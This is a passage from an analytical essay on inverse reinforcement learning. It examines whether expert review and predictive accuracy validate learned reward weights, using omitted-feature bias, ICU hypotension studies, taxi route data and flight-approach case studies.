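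*Pushing the Limits for Judgmental Consistency* (Yu and Kuncel, 2020) repeated the comparison with 847 candidates for management jobs. Psychologists had rated each candidate on seven qualities, such as leadership and motivation, and then given an overall rating. Yu and Kuncel replaced the overall rating with a weighted sum of the seven ratings, with random positive weights that were the same for every candidate. Across three samples, the random sums predicted later job performance better than the psychologists' overall ratings in 77%, 100% and 100% of 10,000 runs.

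This result does not show that the psychologists' opinions about the weights were worthless. When Yu and Kuncel drew new random weights for each candidate, the sums predicted about half as well as before. That suggests the psychologists' main problem was inconsistency from one candidate to the next. A reviewer of a single table of reward weights does not have that problem.

The more relevant comparison for a plausibility review is between random and fitted weights. In Yu and Kuncel's samples, random weights had average correlations of 0.18, 0.34 and 0.24 with performance, compared with 0.25, 0.40 and 0.30 for the weights that best fit the same data. The sizes of the weights mattered, but a well-chosen list with correct signs supplied most of the predictive power.

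A fitted reward with the expected signs and reasonable predictions is roughly what a good feature list would produce with almost any weights. A reviewer who has no firm opinion about how large the weights should be is therefore mostly approving the feature list again when they approve the weights.

### Where the comparison with rewards stops

Dawes wanted to predict an outcome, which is easier when many sets of weights work about equally well. As with shaping, this ambiguity is a problem for someone who wants to know what an agent values, because they need more data to find out which set is right.

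Dawes's result applies to variables that are unrelated or that rise and fall together, but choices often involve variables where one rises as the other falls. If X and Y have equal variance, the correlation between X + 2Y and 2X + Y is 0.80 when X and Y are uncorrelated and zero when their correlation is −0.8. The commuter faces this kind of tradeoff, because the route with fewer turns takes longer.

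Such conflicts are common because sensible agents ignore options that are worse in every respect. Dawes mentions a dispute over which bullet the Denver police should use. All but eight of the available bullets were inferior to some other bullet when judged on both stopping power and the risk of harm. Any set of weights would have picked one of those eight, but the weights determined which. Stillwell and Edwards also showed that choices become sensitive to the weights once the inferior options are removed.

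The sizes of a fitted reward's weights can also determine what a machine does, because a machine acting on that reward searches for the best available trade-off. The studies of improper models therefore show only that correct signs and fair predictions are easy to get from a good feature list. A reviewer with a well-founded opinion about the sizes of the weights could still add a lot.

### A missing feature can make a wrong weight look right

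In these examples the list contained the right variables. A wrong list can also produce weights that an expert would approve. Suppose a driver's true weights are +1 on progress, 0 on distance from the kerb and −2 on the number of pedestrians nearby. The designers leave pedestrians off the list, perhaps because the recording car had no sensor for them. On the recorded roads people stay on the pavement, and each extra metre from the kerb goes with 0.6 fewer pedestrians nearby:

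pedestrians = a − 0.6 × kerb distance + u

Here a is a constant and u is variation unrelated to progress or kerb distance. Substituting this into the true reward gives

R = progress − 2 × pedestrians = progress + 1.2 × kerb distance − 2a − 2u

A least-squares fit of R to progress and kerb distance returns weights of +1 and +1.2. More generally, the fitted weight on a listed feature is its true weight plus the omitted feature's weight times the slope that links them:

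fitted kerb weight = 0 + (−2) × (−0.6) = +1.2

A driving instructor would probably approve of the fitted weight on distance from the kerb. Careful drivers keep away from the kerb, partly because pedestrians are there. The instructor's belief and the fitted weight come from the same correlation, so they would agree whether or not this driver cares about the kerb itself.

The error becomes dangerous on a road where people wait on a central island, because moving away from the kerb brings the car closer to them. If each metre away from the kerb adds 0.6 pedestrians, the true reward falls by 1.2 per metre while the fitted reward rises by 1.2. A machine trained on the fitted reward would steer towards the island.

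This result is exact for least squares, which inverse reinforcement learning can rarely use because the records contain the driver's choices and not the reward. For a maximum-entropy fit, the formula is an approximation. The leftover variation u looks like randomness in the driver's choices, and because the model scales the weights relative to that randomness, both weights tend to shrink towards zero. Their ratio, which is what a reviewer would read, is about 1.2 to 1 and is less affected. The relevant slope is also the slope across the options open to the driver at each moment, which may differ from the slope across recorded positions.

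Haug and colleagues measure how serious an omission could be. They scale the true weights to length 1 and take the length of the part that the learner's features cannot represent, which they call the teaching risk. The driver's weights are 1 for progress, 0 for kerb distance and −2 for pedestrians. Their length is √5, so leaving out pedestrians gives a teaching risk of 2/√5, or 0.89 out of a maximum of 1. Leaving out progress would give 0.45, and leaving out kerb distance would give 0.

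If a learner matches the expert on every feature it can see, its true performance can differ from the expert's by at most the teaching risk times the distance between their full feature expectations. Calculating this bound requires the true reward weights, so designers can use it to think through an invented example, but not to check a feature list for a real driver whose reward they do not know.

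### Detecting that no reward on the list fits

Omitting a feature may leave a trace in the data. Haug and colleagues prove that if the teaching risk is above zero, the expert's best policy is not optimal for any reward the learner can express, except a reward of zero everywhere, so the expert will appear to make mistakes. But the proof assumes that the set of achievable feature expectations has a smooth boundary. In a problem with finitely many states, that set has corners, and a policy at a corner can be optimal for many different rewards, including wrong ones.

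Bobu and colleagues tried to detect the apparent mistakes in practice. They used the maximum-entropy model, with costs in place of rewards and one extra number, β:

P(x | θ, β) ∝ exp(−β θ·Φ(x))

The weights θ have a fixed length, and β measures how closely the person's movements follow them. A β of zero means random movement, and a very high β means nearly perfect movement. Researchers usually fix β in advance, but Bobu and colleagues estimated it together with the weights. If a person cares about something on the feature list, some set of weights should explain the movement with a high β. If β is low for every set of weights, the list is probably missing something.

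Twelve people guided a robot arm holding a cup of coffee from a shelf to a table, past a laptop. The robot's three features were the efficiency of the motion, distance from the table and closeness to the laptop. When the researchers asked people to keep the cup away from the laptop, ten of the twelve demonstrations gave the correct weights with a high β. When they asked people to keep the cup away from their own bodies, a distance that was not among the features, β was correctly low for every set of weights.

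The method then failed for some participants when the starting position changed. They were again protecting their own bodies, but several of their movements also kept the cup away from the laptop. For those movements, the analysis returned a high β and a large weight on avoiding the laptop. This is the same error as in the kerb example, now in a laboratory, and a reviewer would have found nothing odd about someone wanting to keep coffee off a computer. Other participants passed close to the laptop, and β was low again when all twelve demonstrations were combined, though the analysis still slightly favoured the laptop explanation.

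The opposite error also occurred when people were asked to keep the cup close to the table. They lowered it gradually, whereas the researchers' version of the feature rewarded dropping straight to the table and staying there. Single demonstrations therefore looked noisy even though the right feature was on the list, but all twelve together gave the correct weights.

Bobu and colleagues then tested whether the estimate was useful when people correct a robot by pushing it. They first collected pushes from another twelve people and found that estimated β was higher when the push concerned a listed feature. In a final study, also with twelve people, they used a robot that learned less from pushes with a low β. When the relevant feature was missing, this robot ended up closer to the target behaviour than one that treated every push as informative, but there was no significant difference when the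 feature was present. Participants noticed fewer unwanted changes, but did not rate the robot as significantly better at completing the task.

The paper acknowledges several limits. A richer set of features can explain almost any single demonstration, so the errors caused by a wrong list may look like slight noise unless the data are plentiful and varied. A low β can also mean that the list is fine and the model of human error is wrong. The experiments covered one simple kind of task with a few features. The correlated demonstrations also suggest that the better a listed feature stands in for a missing one, the less misfit there is to detect and the more convincing the wrong weight will look to a reviewer.

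### Estimating how much is missing

Medical records often omit something the doctors could see. *Quantifying Potential Observation Missingness in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Benac, Hüyük and colleagues, 2026) describes hypothetical doctors who give treatment A to patients with low blood pressure and treatment B to everyone else. A quarter of the patients have low blood pressure, but the dataset does not record it. An ordinary fit might assign B the higher reward and imply that doctors choose wrongly 25% of the time. The doctors may equally have chosen correctly every time, for a reason missing from the data. The choice between these explanations depends on whether the reader trusts the records or the doctors more, and Benac and colleagues assume the doctors were close to optimal.

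The method estimates how much information would have to be missing for the recorded decisions to be nearly optimal. It first fits one reward to all the records and freezes it. It then adds a separate adjustment to the reward for each patient, penalizing large adjustments, until the recorded decisions look nearly optimal. The average size of the adjustments measures how much information may be missing.

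In simulated navigation tasks, the measure rose with the amount of information the researchers had hidden. It was 1.2 when one hidden fact determined one turn, 1.1 when one hidden fact determined two turns, and 2.7 when two independent hidden facts determined the two turns. The researchers also hid features in a simulator of cancer treatment and in records of 1,684 intensive-care stays by patients with low blood pressure.

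| Task | Features available to the fit | Decisions matched before adjustment | Size of adjustment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cancer simulator | All but one | 94% | 0.54 |
| Cancer simulator | Time and two tissue measures | 92% | 0.91 |
| Cancer simulator | Time only | 88% | 1.65 |
| Intensive care | All 15 | 63% | 5.63 |
| Intensive care | Time and weak predictors | 55% | 13.56 |
| Intensive care | Time only | 55% | 13.66 |

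In the intensive-care results, adding features that barely predict treatment left the measure almost unchanged, while adding all the recorded features cut it by more than half. This is encouraging because it means a long feature list would not score well merely for being long. The numbers are comparable only within a task, since the two tasks differ in the number of possible actions and in how the method represents the adjustments.

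After the adjustments, the model matched about 90% of the intensive-care decisions. This is less impressive than it sounds because each stay had 120 adjustable numbers of its own for an average of about 59 hourly decisions, although the penalty kept many of those numbers near zero. The size of the adjustment is more informative than the improved match, but it does not show whether information was missing or the doctors were inconsistent, because the method assumes that they were consistent. Benac and colleagues also warn that the adjustments may be hard to learn when there are many features.

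A listed feature can stand in well for missing ones. In the time-only row for the cancer simulator, a fit using only the month matched 88% of the treatment decisions, although the simulator's reward depends on tumour size and drug dose. If a listed feature tracked a missing one perfectly, the fit would need no adjustment and the measure would be zero, even though the weight described the wrong priority.

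Economists and statisticians have long asked a related question about regressions, namely how strong an unrecorded variable would have to be to overturn a result. An omitted feature could account for the entire kerb weight of +1.2 if the feature's weight times its slope on kerb distance equalled 1.2. Pedestrians with a weight of −2 and a slope of −0.6 would be enough, as would parked cars with a weight of −4 and a slope of −0.3. A traffic engineer who had seen the recorded roads could probably say whether anything on them meets this condition.

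## Two intensive-care studies in which clinical knowledge entered twice

Intensive-care medicine is a good place to test the circularity argument because researchers there have fitted rewards to thousands of recorded treatments and then compared the results with medical opinion. Two such studies concern hypotension (dangerously low blood pressure). Srinivasan and Doshi-Velez (2020), in *Interpretable Batch IRL to Extract Clinician Goals in ICU Hypotension Management*, asked an intensive-care specialist to review a reward with five features. Chang, Adam and colleagues (2021), in *Extracting Expert's Goals by What-if Interpretable Modeling*, compared two rewards with 29 features against clinical guidelines.

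Both teams used MIMIC-III, a public database of intensive-care records from a hospital in Boston. Doctors there treated hypotension with intravenous fluids, vasopressors (drugs that raise blood pressure), or both. Doctors disagree about how to apply the treatment guidelines, so it isn't obvious in advance what a particular group of doctors was trying to achieve.

### Five features in three ranges

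Srinivasan and Doshi-Velez wanted a reward that a clinician could understand. Using the records of 16,502 patients, they divided each stay into half-hour steps and sorted the doses of each of the two treatments into five levels, which gave 25 possible actions at every step.

The researchers adapted adversarial inverse reinforcement learning. One program generates treatment decisions, and a second, the discriminator, learns to distinguish them from the recorded ones. The discriminator's scores supply a reward, which the first program is trained to increase. Training alternates between the two programs until the discriminator can no longer tell generated decisions from recorded ones. Since the researchers couldn't try out treatments on patients, they predicted each treatment's effect by looking up similar patients who had received it.

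Clinical knowledge shaped the design in two ways. In interviews, intensivists tended to describe patients in discrete terms, for example by calling a blood pressure acceptable or concerning. The researchers therefore split each feature into low, medium and high ranges and gave every combination of ranges its own reward. Using all 18 recorded measurements would have produced 3¹⁸ combinations, or about 387 million, so the researchers chose five features "in consultation with clinicians": mean blood pressure, heart rate, urine output, creatinine (a waste product that builds up when the kidneys fail) and lactate (which rises when tissues are short of oxygen). That left 3⁵ = 243 combinations, and a sparsity penalty pushed all but about 73 of their rewards close to zero.

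Fitting to the data still determined where the boundaries between ranges lay and how much reward each combination received, and nothing required the reward to be greater for higher blood pressure.

But none of the five features measures the vasopressor dose. Srinivasan and Doshi-Velez explain in their introduction that an intensivist gives a vasopressor to raise blood pressure but also tries to keep the dose low, because too much is dangerous. They add that people often forget to mention goals of this kind.

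The policy trained with the readable reward also matched the doctors less often, picking the recorded action in 64.4% of held-out decisions, compared with 71.1% for a version that used an unrestricted neural network as the reward. Both started from a policy trained only to imitate the doctors, which had matched 73.7%. Srinivasan and Doshi-Velez conclude that the readable version "sacrifices little", while Chang and colleagues describe the same gap as "much lower" performance. Most of the mismatches involved high doses. The researchers suspect that five features and a few boundaries could not capture what doctors consider in extreme cases.

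The researchers did not show a clinician the reward that better explained the doctors' decisions, because they had no clear way to summarize it. When they approximated it with a 243-leaf decision tree, the typical error was 0.8 on a scale from −1 to 1. The intensivist therefore reviewed the other reward, which the designers had built to resemble the way intensivists talk.

### The intensivist's verdicts

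Srinivasan and Doshi-Velez asked the reviewer, a practising intensivist, to compare the learned boundaries with the values at which clinicians step up treatment, and they report his reactions in some detail. They do not say whether he had helped choose the features or was among the intensivists they interviewed. If he was involved in either way, he was partly reviewing his own advice.

He thought the upper boundary for blood pressure made sense. He might have disagreed if the fit had put the boundary elsewhere, as it could have. The strictness of this test depends on how large an error he would have accepted, and the paper reports no acceptable range that he named in advance.

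The lower boundary, at about 47 mmHg, was lower than he expected. He accepted it, reasoning that a doctor might act at 55 to avoid reaching 47. It is reasonable to distinguish a state to avoid from a trigger for action, but that distinction would justify almost any boundary below the usual treatment threshold. His explanation also implies that these doctors stepped up treatment at around 55, which could have been checked in the same records, but the researchers report no such check.

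For urine output, the lower boundary matched the values at which he would act. But he had just accepted a blood-pressure boundary well below the point at which he would act, so the match is weaker support for the urine-output boundary than it would be on its own. If a boundary can lie at or below the trigger for treatment, only one above the trigger would clearly have failed.

The boundaries for heart rate, lactate and creatinine differed from his. He suggested that these treatments mainly target blood pressure and urine output, so weaker signals in the other features could be expected. This may well be true, but with that explanation available, hardly any boundary on those three features could have counted as evidence against the reward.

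The reward favoured higher blood pressure and higher urine output, and he also confirmed that doctors want both from these treatments. The fit could have failed this test, since one of the rewards in the study by Chang and colleagues was fitted to the same database and got both directions wrong. His confirmation is therefore evidence that the fit had avoided a gross error. It adds little to what anyone knew about the doctors, because everyone involved already knew that they give vasopressors to raise blood pressure.

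The rewards for heart rate, lactate and creatinine followed his idea of better health. Srinivasan and Doshi-Velez found this interesting because the treatments don't directly target those measurements, and suggest that clinicians may be protecting them implicitly. A simpler explanation is that the features are correlated, so a fit could reward low lactate merely because lactate improves along with blood pressure. The opposite result would have been acceptable too, since elsewhere in the paper Srinivasan and Doshi-Velez note that creatinine gives no strong signal and suggest that this is because the treatments don't directly control it.

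His one clear objection also concerned creatinine. Some of the intermediate rewards penalized a bad creatinine level more than a bad blood pressure, which he thought was wrong because fluids and vasopressors can do little about creatinine. This objection did count against the reward. It was about how much each measurement should matter, and choosing sensible features is less likely to get that right than the direction of each effect. The researchers replied that their reward only approximates the doctors' behaviour, and left improvements based on such comments to future work.

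His objection has some independent support. When the researchers repeated the fit, the combinations with extreme rewards were similar each time, but the order of those with small and intermediate rewards changed. He had approved the stable part of the reward and objected to the unstable part, which suggests that his judgement reflected a real difference between them. The stable part could still be wrong, because every run used the same five features, and a missing feature could have distorted all the runs in the same way.

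The review made him more confident about choosing a reward for reinforcement learning. Srinivasan and Doshi-Velez write that it also exposed features he "may not have remembered to include". However, it could only remind him of features already on the list. They acknowledge that other readable rewards might fit the data equally well, and argue that expert validation "protects us from catastrophic outputs". The creatinine objection supports that argument for errors that look odd to a doctor. Leaving out the dose is a different kind of error, and they report no comment from him about it.

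### Two rewards that disagree about what doctors want

Chang and colleagues used a much longer list, with 29 measurements that change over time. Their data covered 9,404 intensive-care stays in two-hour steps. They based the reward on the patient's predicted condition at the next step because they assumed that doctors choose a treatment by asking what would happen if they gave it. They trained a neural network to make these predictions and reweighted the records to correct for sicker patients receiving more treatment.

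They then fitted rewards of different forms. One was the usual weighted sum, or linear reward, and another was an additive reward:

R = f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + f₂₉(x₂₉)

The linear reward uses a straight line for each measurement, while the additive reward uses a curve that a reader can inspect on a graph. The linear version matched 74.8% (±0.4 points) of the doctors' decisions and the additive version matched 74.7% (±0.3 points), so neither was clearly better by this measure.

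The rewards themselves were very different. These are some of the measurements that the paper discusses:

| Measurement | Additive reward | Linear reward |
|---|---|---|
| Mean arterial pressure | Rises above 65, falls above 100 | Rises slightly |
| Systolic blood pressure | Low when pressure is low, still high near 200 | Falls as pressure rises |
| Lactate | Drops above 2 | Rises |
| Consciousness (Glasgow Coma Scale) | Rises as the patient becomes more alert | Falls |
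| Urine output | Much lower below 50 | Higher for lower output |
| Oxygen in the blood | High below 80, drops above 100 | Rises |
| ALT, a sign of liver damage | Drops above 50 | Rises |
| Heart rate | Higher for slower rates, even at 20 | Higher for slower rates |

Altogether, the paper discusses 16 measurements. For ten of them, the linear reward ran against the additive one or against medical knowledge.

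Intensive-care doctors routinely monitor all these measurements, yet the fitted reward implied that the doctors were trying to make their patients less conscious, which no clinician would accept. So it is false that almost any result would pass review for this fit, whose signs were free to vary. Approval by a reviewer willing to object could have had a likelihood ratio well above 1.

However, some of the linear reward's failures were inevitable. Chang and colleagues chose the additive form because doctors usually try to keep vital signs within a middle range, such as a temperature between 36 and 38 degrees. They then judged both rewards against normal ranges. A straight line cannot peak in the middle, so the linear reward would have failed on temperature regardless of the data.

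Measurements that are better in one direction provide a fairer comparison. Higher values are better for consciousness and, at least in this comparison, urine output. Lower values are better for lactate, ALT, bilirubin and the share of oxygen the patient needs in inhaled air. A straight line with the right slope would have been enough for all six, but the linear reward had the wrong slope on every one.

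Chang and colleagues suggest that a linear model reverses the signs of correlated features to compensate for its inability to fit a curve. If so, the wrong signs result from giving the reward the wrong form, and the additive reward could have the same problem if its form is also wrong.

### A ground truth borrowed from another study

Chang and colleagues used a "clinician-designed reward" as the ground truth for mean arterial pressure and lactate. They took it from *POPCORN*, in which Futoma, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (2020) trained a treatment policy on the same database. Futoma and colleagues consulted a critical-care physician and gave the highest reward for any mean arterial pressure of 65 or more, lower rewards below that, and zero below 30. This reward expressed what treatment ought to achieve, and they did not infer it from the doctors' decisions. They used the lactate reward to test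 whether their models could transfer to a new task, and do not mention that a physician helped design it.

The additive reward agreed with this standard only in part. Chang and colleagues present the additive reward's fall at blood pressures above 100 as a match, but the reward that *POPCORN* describes stays at its maximum for any pressure above 65. The designed reward also allows a lower pressure in patients who are producing enough urine, because doctors worry less about them. An additive reward cannot represent this, since its curve for blood pressure must be the same whatever the urine output. If the designed reward were the ground truth, the additive reward would have the wrong form too.

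For most of the other measurements, the standard was a list of normal ranges. The sources include pages from the Mayo Clinic, the Cleveland Clinic, Healthline, WebMD and Wikipedia, many written for the general public. The ranges mostly describe healthy adults, and doctors may have had different priorities for critically ill patients. Chang and colleagues do not report that any clinician reviewed the curves.

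At least one of the reported matches may be a coincidence. The additive reward drops sharply when blood urea nitrogen, a measure of kidney function, reaches about 8, and the listed normal range ends at 8.5 millimoles per litre. American hospitals usually record this measurement in milligrams per decilitre, and in those units the limit is about 24. Chang and colleagues do not mention converting the records. If they didn't, they reported a match with a limit in the wrong units.

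They also treated the two rewards' failures differently. The additive reward was high at a systolic pressure of about 200, which they called an artefact of a tree-based model that stays flat at the extremes. It was also high for low blood oxygen, which they called "likely another artifact". They thought a heart rate of 20 was probably too low to deserve a reward. But they described the linear reward's unexpected slopes as violations of the guidelines.

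The explanations may be correct. A model fitted to patients with low blood pressure probably has few examples of very high pressure. But the linear reward's failures also had a technical explanation, and they still counted against it. If agreement with the guidelines counts in favour of the additive reward and disagreement is dismissed as an artefact, a wrong additive reward has a good chance of passing review.

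The study gives one reason, independent of guidelines, to prefer the additive reward. Chang and colleagues compared how often each policy used each treatment. The policy from the linear reward gave only fluids, while the doctors also used vasopressors. The policy from the additive reward gave both, though at higher doses and more often than the doctors did. This evidence comes from the doctors' own decisions, so it bears more directly on their priorities than a list of healthy values does.

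### The same comparison with a known reward

Chang and colleagues also tested the method on a simulator of sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection, where they could write the true reward. The simulator tracks four vital signs and has three treatments that are either on or off. They used two versions of the true reward, an additive one that peaked at middle values of three vital signs and a linear one. They generated 5,000 treatment histories from a simulated doctor who followed the best policy, then checked which fitted reward was closer to the true one.

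They repeated the test with two discount factors. The simulated doctor plans further ahead at 0.9 and gives the most weight to the next few steps at 0.5. In the table, a smaller distance means the fitted reward is closer to the true one.

| True reward | Discount factor | Distance, linear fit | Distance, additive fit | Total earned, linear fit | Total earned, additive fit | Total earned by the doctor |
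|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Additive | 0.9 | 0.471 | 0.282 | −6.449 | −0.894 | −0.883 |
| Linear | 0.9 | 0.016 | 0.073 | 1.698 | 1.682 | 1.708 |
| Additive | 0.5 | 0.547 | 0.345 | −1.003 | −0.357 | −0.356 |
| Linear | 0.5 | 0.343 | 0.195 | 0.343 | 0.344 | 0.345 |

The linear fit did badly on every measure when the true reward was additive, and came closer when the true reward was linear and the discount factor was 0.9. The first result supports the additive form for the hospital data if real doctors aim for middle ranges, which is a reasonable belief but comes from medical knowledge.

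The last row is the most worrying. The true reward was linear, so the linear fit had the right form, and the researchers had given it the simulator's exact dynamics, which no hospital study has. The fit still got the sign of the glucose slope wrong. Its policy earned 0.343, almost as much as the doctor's 0.345, so a researcher who looked only at performance would not have noticed the error.

A clinician might not have noticed the reversed glucose slope either. The true linear reward increased with glucose up to the highest level, and it favoured low systolic pressure over high. Chang and colleagues acknowledge that their simulated rewards may not make clinical sense. A reviewer who used normal ranges would have objected to the correct reward and had no reason to prefer its glucose slope to the reversed one. The case is artificial, but a reviewer could make the same mistake wherever real practice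 departs from the textbook.

Chang and colleagues conclude that experts need to be able to audit and change a reward. They point out that action matching tests a policy only in situations that the doctors' decisions led to. A policy can also score well for reasons unrelated to its reward. Early in training, they penalized the policy for departing from a straightforward imitation of the doctors. Without this penalty, the additive version's accuracy fell from 74.7% to 12.9%.

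This is a strong argument against relying on accuracy, and an audit would have caught the linear reward. But their audit was a comparison with published ranges. An expert who knew how the Boston doctors worked could have said more about whether the additive reward described them.

### How common the pattern is

Benac and colleagues cite the study by Srinivasan and Doshi-Velez as representative of how medical researchers use inverse reinforcement learning. Other intensive-care studies use clinical knowledge in much the same way, though they differ in how much they infer from the data.

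*Learning "What-if" Explanations for Sequential Decision-Making* fitted a linear reward to antibiotic decisions for 6,631 patients. Temperature received the largest weight, followed by white blood cell count. The paper cites medical guidelines and calls this result "consistent with clinical practice". Its chart shows the size of each weight but not its sign.

The researchers explain that fever and a high white cell count are among the signs that make doctors suspect a serious infection. This explanation fits both a doctor who is trying to lower a fever and one who uses it only as a clue to an infection that needs treatment, and the two might produce the same weights.

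Bovenzi, Carmel and colleagues (2024), in *Pruning the Path to Optimal Care*, assumed that some recorded treatment was poor. They fitted a reward to the treatment histories of patients with hypotension or sepsis, removed the half that departed furthest from it, and fitted the reward again to the rest. They then judged the change partly by whether the patient states with the highest rewards had moved closer to clinical norms.

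The data already reflected those norms. The researchers had filled in any vital sign not yet measured with a normal value that physicians recommended. They had also removed outliers and rare patient states because, with these included, the fit had focused on states they considered unreasonable.

Bovenzi and colleagues report that the best states in the hypotension data were generally closer to normal after the second fit. However, average creatinine, lactate and both liver enzymes had moved slightly further from normal. In the sepsis data, patients in the best states were breathing 100% oxygen on average, up from 97%. Ordinary air contains 21%, and Chang and colleagues put the upper limit of the normal range at 50%. The 100% figure may come from the way the data were recorded or filled in, but by their own standard the researchers should have questioned it. They nevertheless describe the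 best sepsis states as closer to clinical norms.

*Inverse reinforcement learning for intelligent mechanical ventilation and sedative dosing* left the least for the data to determine. Clinicians at the Hospital of the University of Pennsylvania guided the design of the reward, including the acceptable limits for heart rate, breathing rate and oxygen. The researchers fitted only seven weights and restricted them to values between 0 and 1, so no effect could have an unexpected sign.

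They had first tried Abbeel and Ng's method, but it did not converge. They attributed this partly to the length of patients' stays, which depended on things like bed shortages and individual doctors' preferences. They switched to a different method without adding features for either.

The fitted weights ranged from 0.02 to 0.28. The researchers concluded from them that doctors care most about keeping vital signs stable and avoiding extra hours on the ventilator. The printed formula adds the ventilator term to the reward instead of subtracting it, which would reward extra hours. This may be a misprint, but a clinician who saw only the weights and their descriptions could not have caught it.

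The researchers also tried giving all seven terms the same weight, about 0.14. The policy from the fitted weights matched 53.9% of the doctors' decisions, and the one from equal weights matched 53.5%. Three sets of random weights matched only 14% to 24%, so the sizes of the weights clearly affected the predictions. But equal weights, which imply that doctors don't prioritize any of the seven terms over the others, predicted the decisions almost as well as the fitted weights.

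## Whether good prediction makes the weights trustworthy

Researchers usually have more than an expert's approval to go on, because they can also test how well a fitted reward predicts decisions they kept out of the fit. A sympathetic reviewer's approval reflects beliefs shared with the designers, but these decisions do not depend on those beliefs. If the reward predicts them well, the circularity of the review may seem not to matter.

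Whether this objection works depends on what a paper claims about its fitted reward, because different claims need different tests. The paper may claim that the model predicts what the agent does, that the listed features are relevant to the agent's decisions, or that the weights are the agent's own trade-offs.

| Claim | Test that bears on it | How the test can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| The model predicts | Compare its predictions with held-out decisions | The held-out decisions resemble those used in the fit |
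| A feature is relevant | Refit with the feature added or removed | The feature stands in for a missing one |
| The weights are the agent's trade-offs | Change the environment and predict the response | Right and wrong weights predict the same response |

A reward can predict decisions well even if its weights don't reflect what the decision-makers wanted. The two intensive-care rewards matched the doctors' decisions equally well but implied different preferences.

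### Taxi routes in Pittsburgh

Ziebart and colleagues tested their maximum-entropy method on GPS data from 25 taxi drivers, covering over 100,000 miles of driving around Pittsburgh in 12 weeks. The researchers matched the data to a map of more than 300,000 road segments and divided the driving into about 13,000 trips. After discarding trips that were too short, circular or noisy, they fitted the weights to a fifth of the rest and predicted the routes of the other 7,403.

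The reward had 22 features, all taken from the map. They counted a route's miles by road type, speed class and number of lanes, and its turns by kind. The researchers compared the fitted model with two other ways of inferring a reward and with a baseline that assumed drivers take the fastest route.

| Method | Distance matched | Trips at least 90% matched |
|---|---|---|
| Fastest route | 72.4% | 43.1% |
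| Maximum margin | 75.3% | 46.6% |
| Action-based, lowest-cost route | 77.7% | 50.8% |
| Maximum entropy | 78.8% | 53.0% |

The two measures are easy to confuse. Rawat and Rust write that the model correctly predicted nearly 80% of paths, but that figure is the average share of a trip's distance that the model predicted correctly. By the stricter measure, it predicted just over half of the trips.

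The model beat its rivals on thousands of unseen trips, which is good evidence that it predicts well. The result also suggests that drivers care about something besides travel time. But the fastest-route rule matched 72% of the distance with no fitted weights, and the three fitted methods were within four points of one another. Such small differences are weak evidence of which set of weights describes the drivers.

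Ziebart and colleagues did not check the learned weights against anything the drivers said. Their model, like Abbeel and Ng's method, can perform as well as the drivers without recovering the drivers' actual weights, so good performance is weak evidence that the learned weights are correct.

A fitted penalty can improve predictions even if no one cares about what it penalizes. For example, the model adds 1.4 seconds for every road segment, which discourages routes made up of many short roads. Drivers are unlikely to count segments, and the number of segments depends partly on how the map's makers divided the roads. The penalty may stand in for delays at junctions.

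### Adding what the drivers said mattered

*Navigate Like a Cabbie* (Ziebart, Maas and colleagues, 2008), by the same team, reports how the drivers rated influences on their routes, from 1 (no influence) to 5 (strong influence). Accidents and construction had the highest average ratings, at 4.50 and 4.42. The time of day and sporting events both averaged about 4.3, and weather averaged 3.6. The earlier model had outperformed its rivals with none of these factors among its 22 features.

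The researchers then added traffic reports of accidents, congestion and closures to the features, gave the road features separate weights for different times of day and for weekdays and weekends, and refitted the model. They tested it on 55,725 decisions at junctions where the driver had a choice.

| Method | Turns predicted correctly |
|---|---|
| Random guess | 46.4% |
| Best model based on previous road segments | 86.2% |
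| Fitted reward without context | 91.0% |
| Fitted reward with context | 93.2% |

The added features removed about a quarter of the remaining errors, which is evidence that they are relevant. They may still be stand-ins for what people care about. For example, a driver who avoids the motorway at 5 p.m. is probably avoiding traffic, and would use the motorway at that hour if it were empty.

The refit also raises a doubt about the original weights. If drivers avoid the motorway at rush hour and prefer it at other times, a single motorway weight is an average that is wrong for both. The paper charts only one set of road costs, so readers cannot see how much they changed when the context was added. That comparison would have revealed more about the weights than the gain in accuracy does.

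Route predictions improved too, to 82.6% of distance and 61.0% of trips. The fastest-route baseline scored almost the same as before, so the new test trips were probably about as hard. But the researchers now fitted the model to 80% of the trips instead of 20%, so the improvement may be due to the extra data. They also gave every road segment its own weight to account for influences they had not recorded. These weights can improve predictions, but there are hundreds of thousands of them, too many for a reviewer to read.

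Both papers fitted one set of weights to all 25 drivers, so the weights may not describe any individual driver. In a separate survey of 21 students, Ziebart and colleagues found that nine disliked routes through unfamiliar areas, eight liked them and four did not care. A single weight for unfamiliarity, fitted to all 21 students, would be close to zero and would describe only the four who did not care.

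Refitting can also show that a feature matters without settling what it means. In *Courteous Autonomous Cars*, Sun, Zhan and colleagues (2018) fitted rewards to recorded human driving with and without a courtesy term, which measures how much a car's behaviour lowers another driver's reward compared with some alternative. Including the term brought the model's trajectories significantly closer to the real ones.

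But what a courteous car does depends on the alternative its behaviour is compared with. In one of their simulations, a human driver wants to turn right in front of an approaching autonomous car. A courteous car slows down and lets the human go first if the alternative is that the car had not been there, but goes first if the alternative is that it had kept its speed. A reviewer who approved a positive weight on "courtesy" could be approving either behaviour.

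### Pilots in 27 states

Chen and colleagues make a stronger claim about their weights. They studied 3,325 flights from Lhasa to Chengdu, none of which had exceeded a safety limit, and assigned each second of the approach to one of 27 states. They defined the states by dividing vertical speed, heading change and acceleration into three ranges each. The aircraft spent 90% of the time in state 13, which combines the three middle ranges: a descent of 400 to 1,000 feet a minute, a heading change of no more than 1 degree a second and a speed change of no more than 2 knots a second.

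The researchers took reference points for the ranges from aircraft manuals and adjusted the boundaries to fit the data. The reward had ten features, one for each of the nine ranges and one for state 13. The researchers used the 20% of training flights that had spent the largest share of time in state 13 as expert demonstrations.

This encoding cannot capture the study's own contrast between a pilot who descends steadily and one whose rate of descent varies between 400 and 1,000 feet a minute. Both stay in the middle range for vertical speed, so if their heading and airspeed are steady, both are in state 13 throughout and the reward gives them the same score.

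Nobody had labelled any of the real flights as bad, so the researchers altered normal flights to produce 510 deviant ones for testing the scores. They measured performance by AUROC, the chance that a score ranks a random deviant flight as worse than a random normal one. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

| Score | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Fitted reward, combined score | 0.941 |
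| Variety of states visited | 0.936 |
| Fitted reward, average state value | 0.928 |
| Share of time in state 13 | 0.926 |
| Frequency of state changes | 0.898 |
| Hand-set reward | 0.685 |

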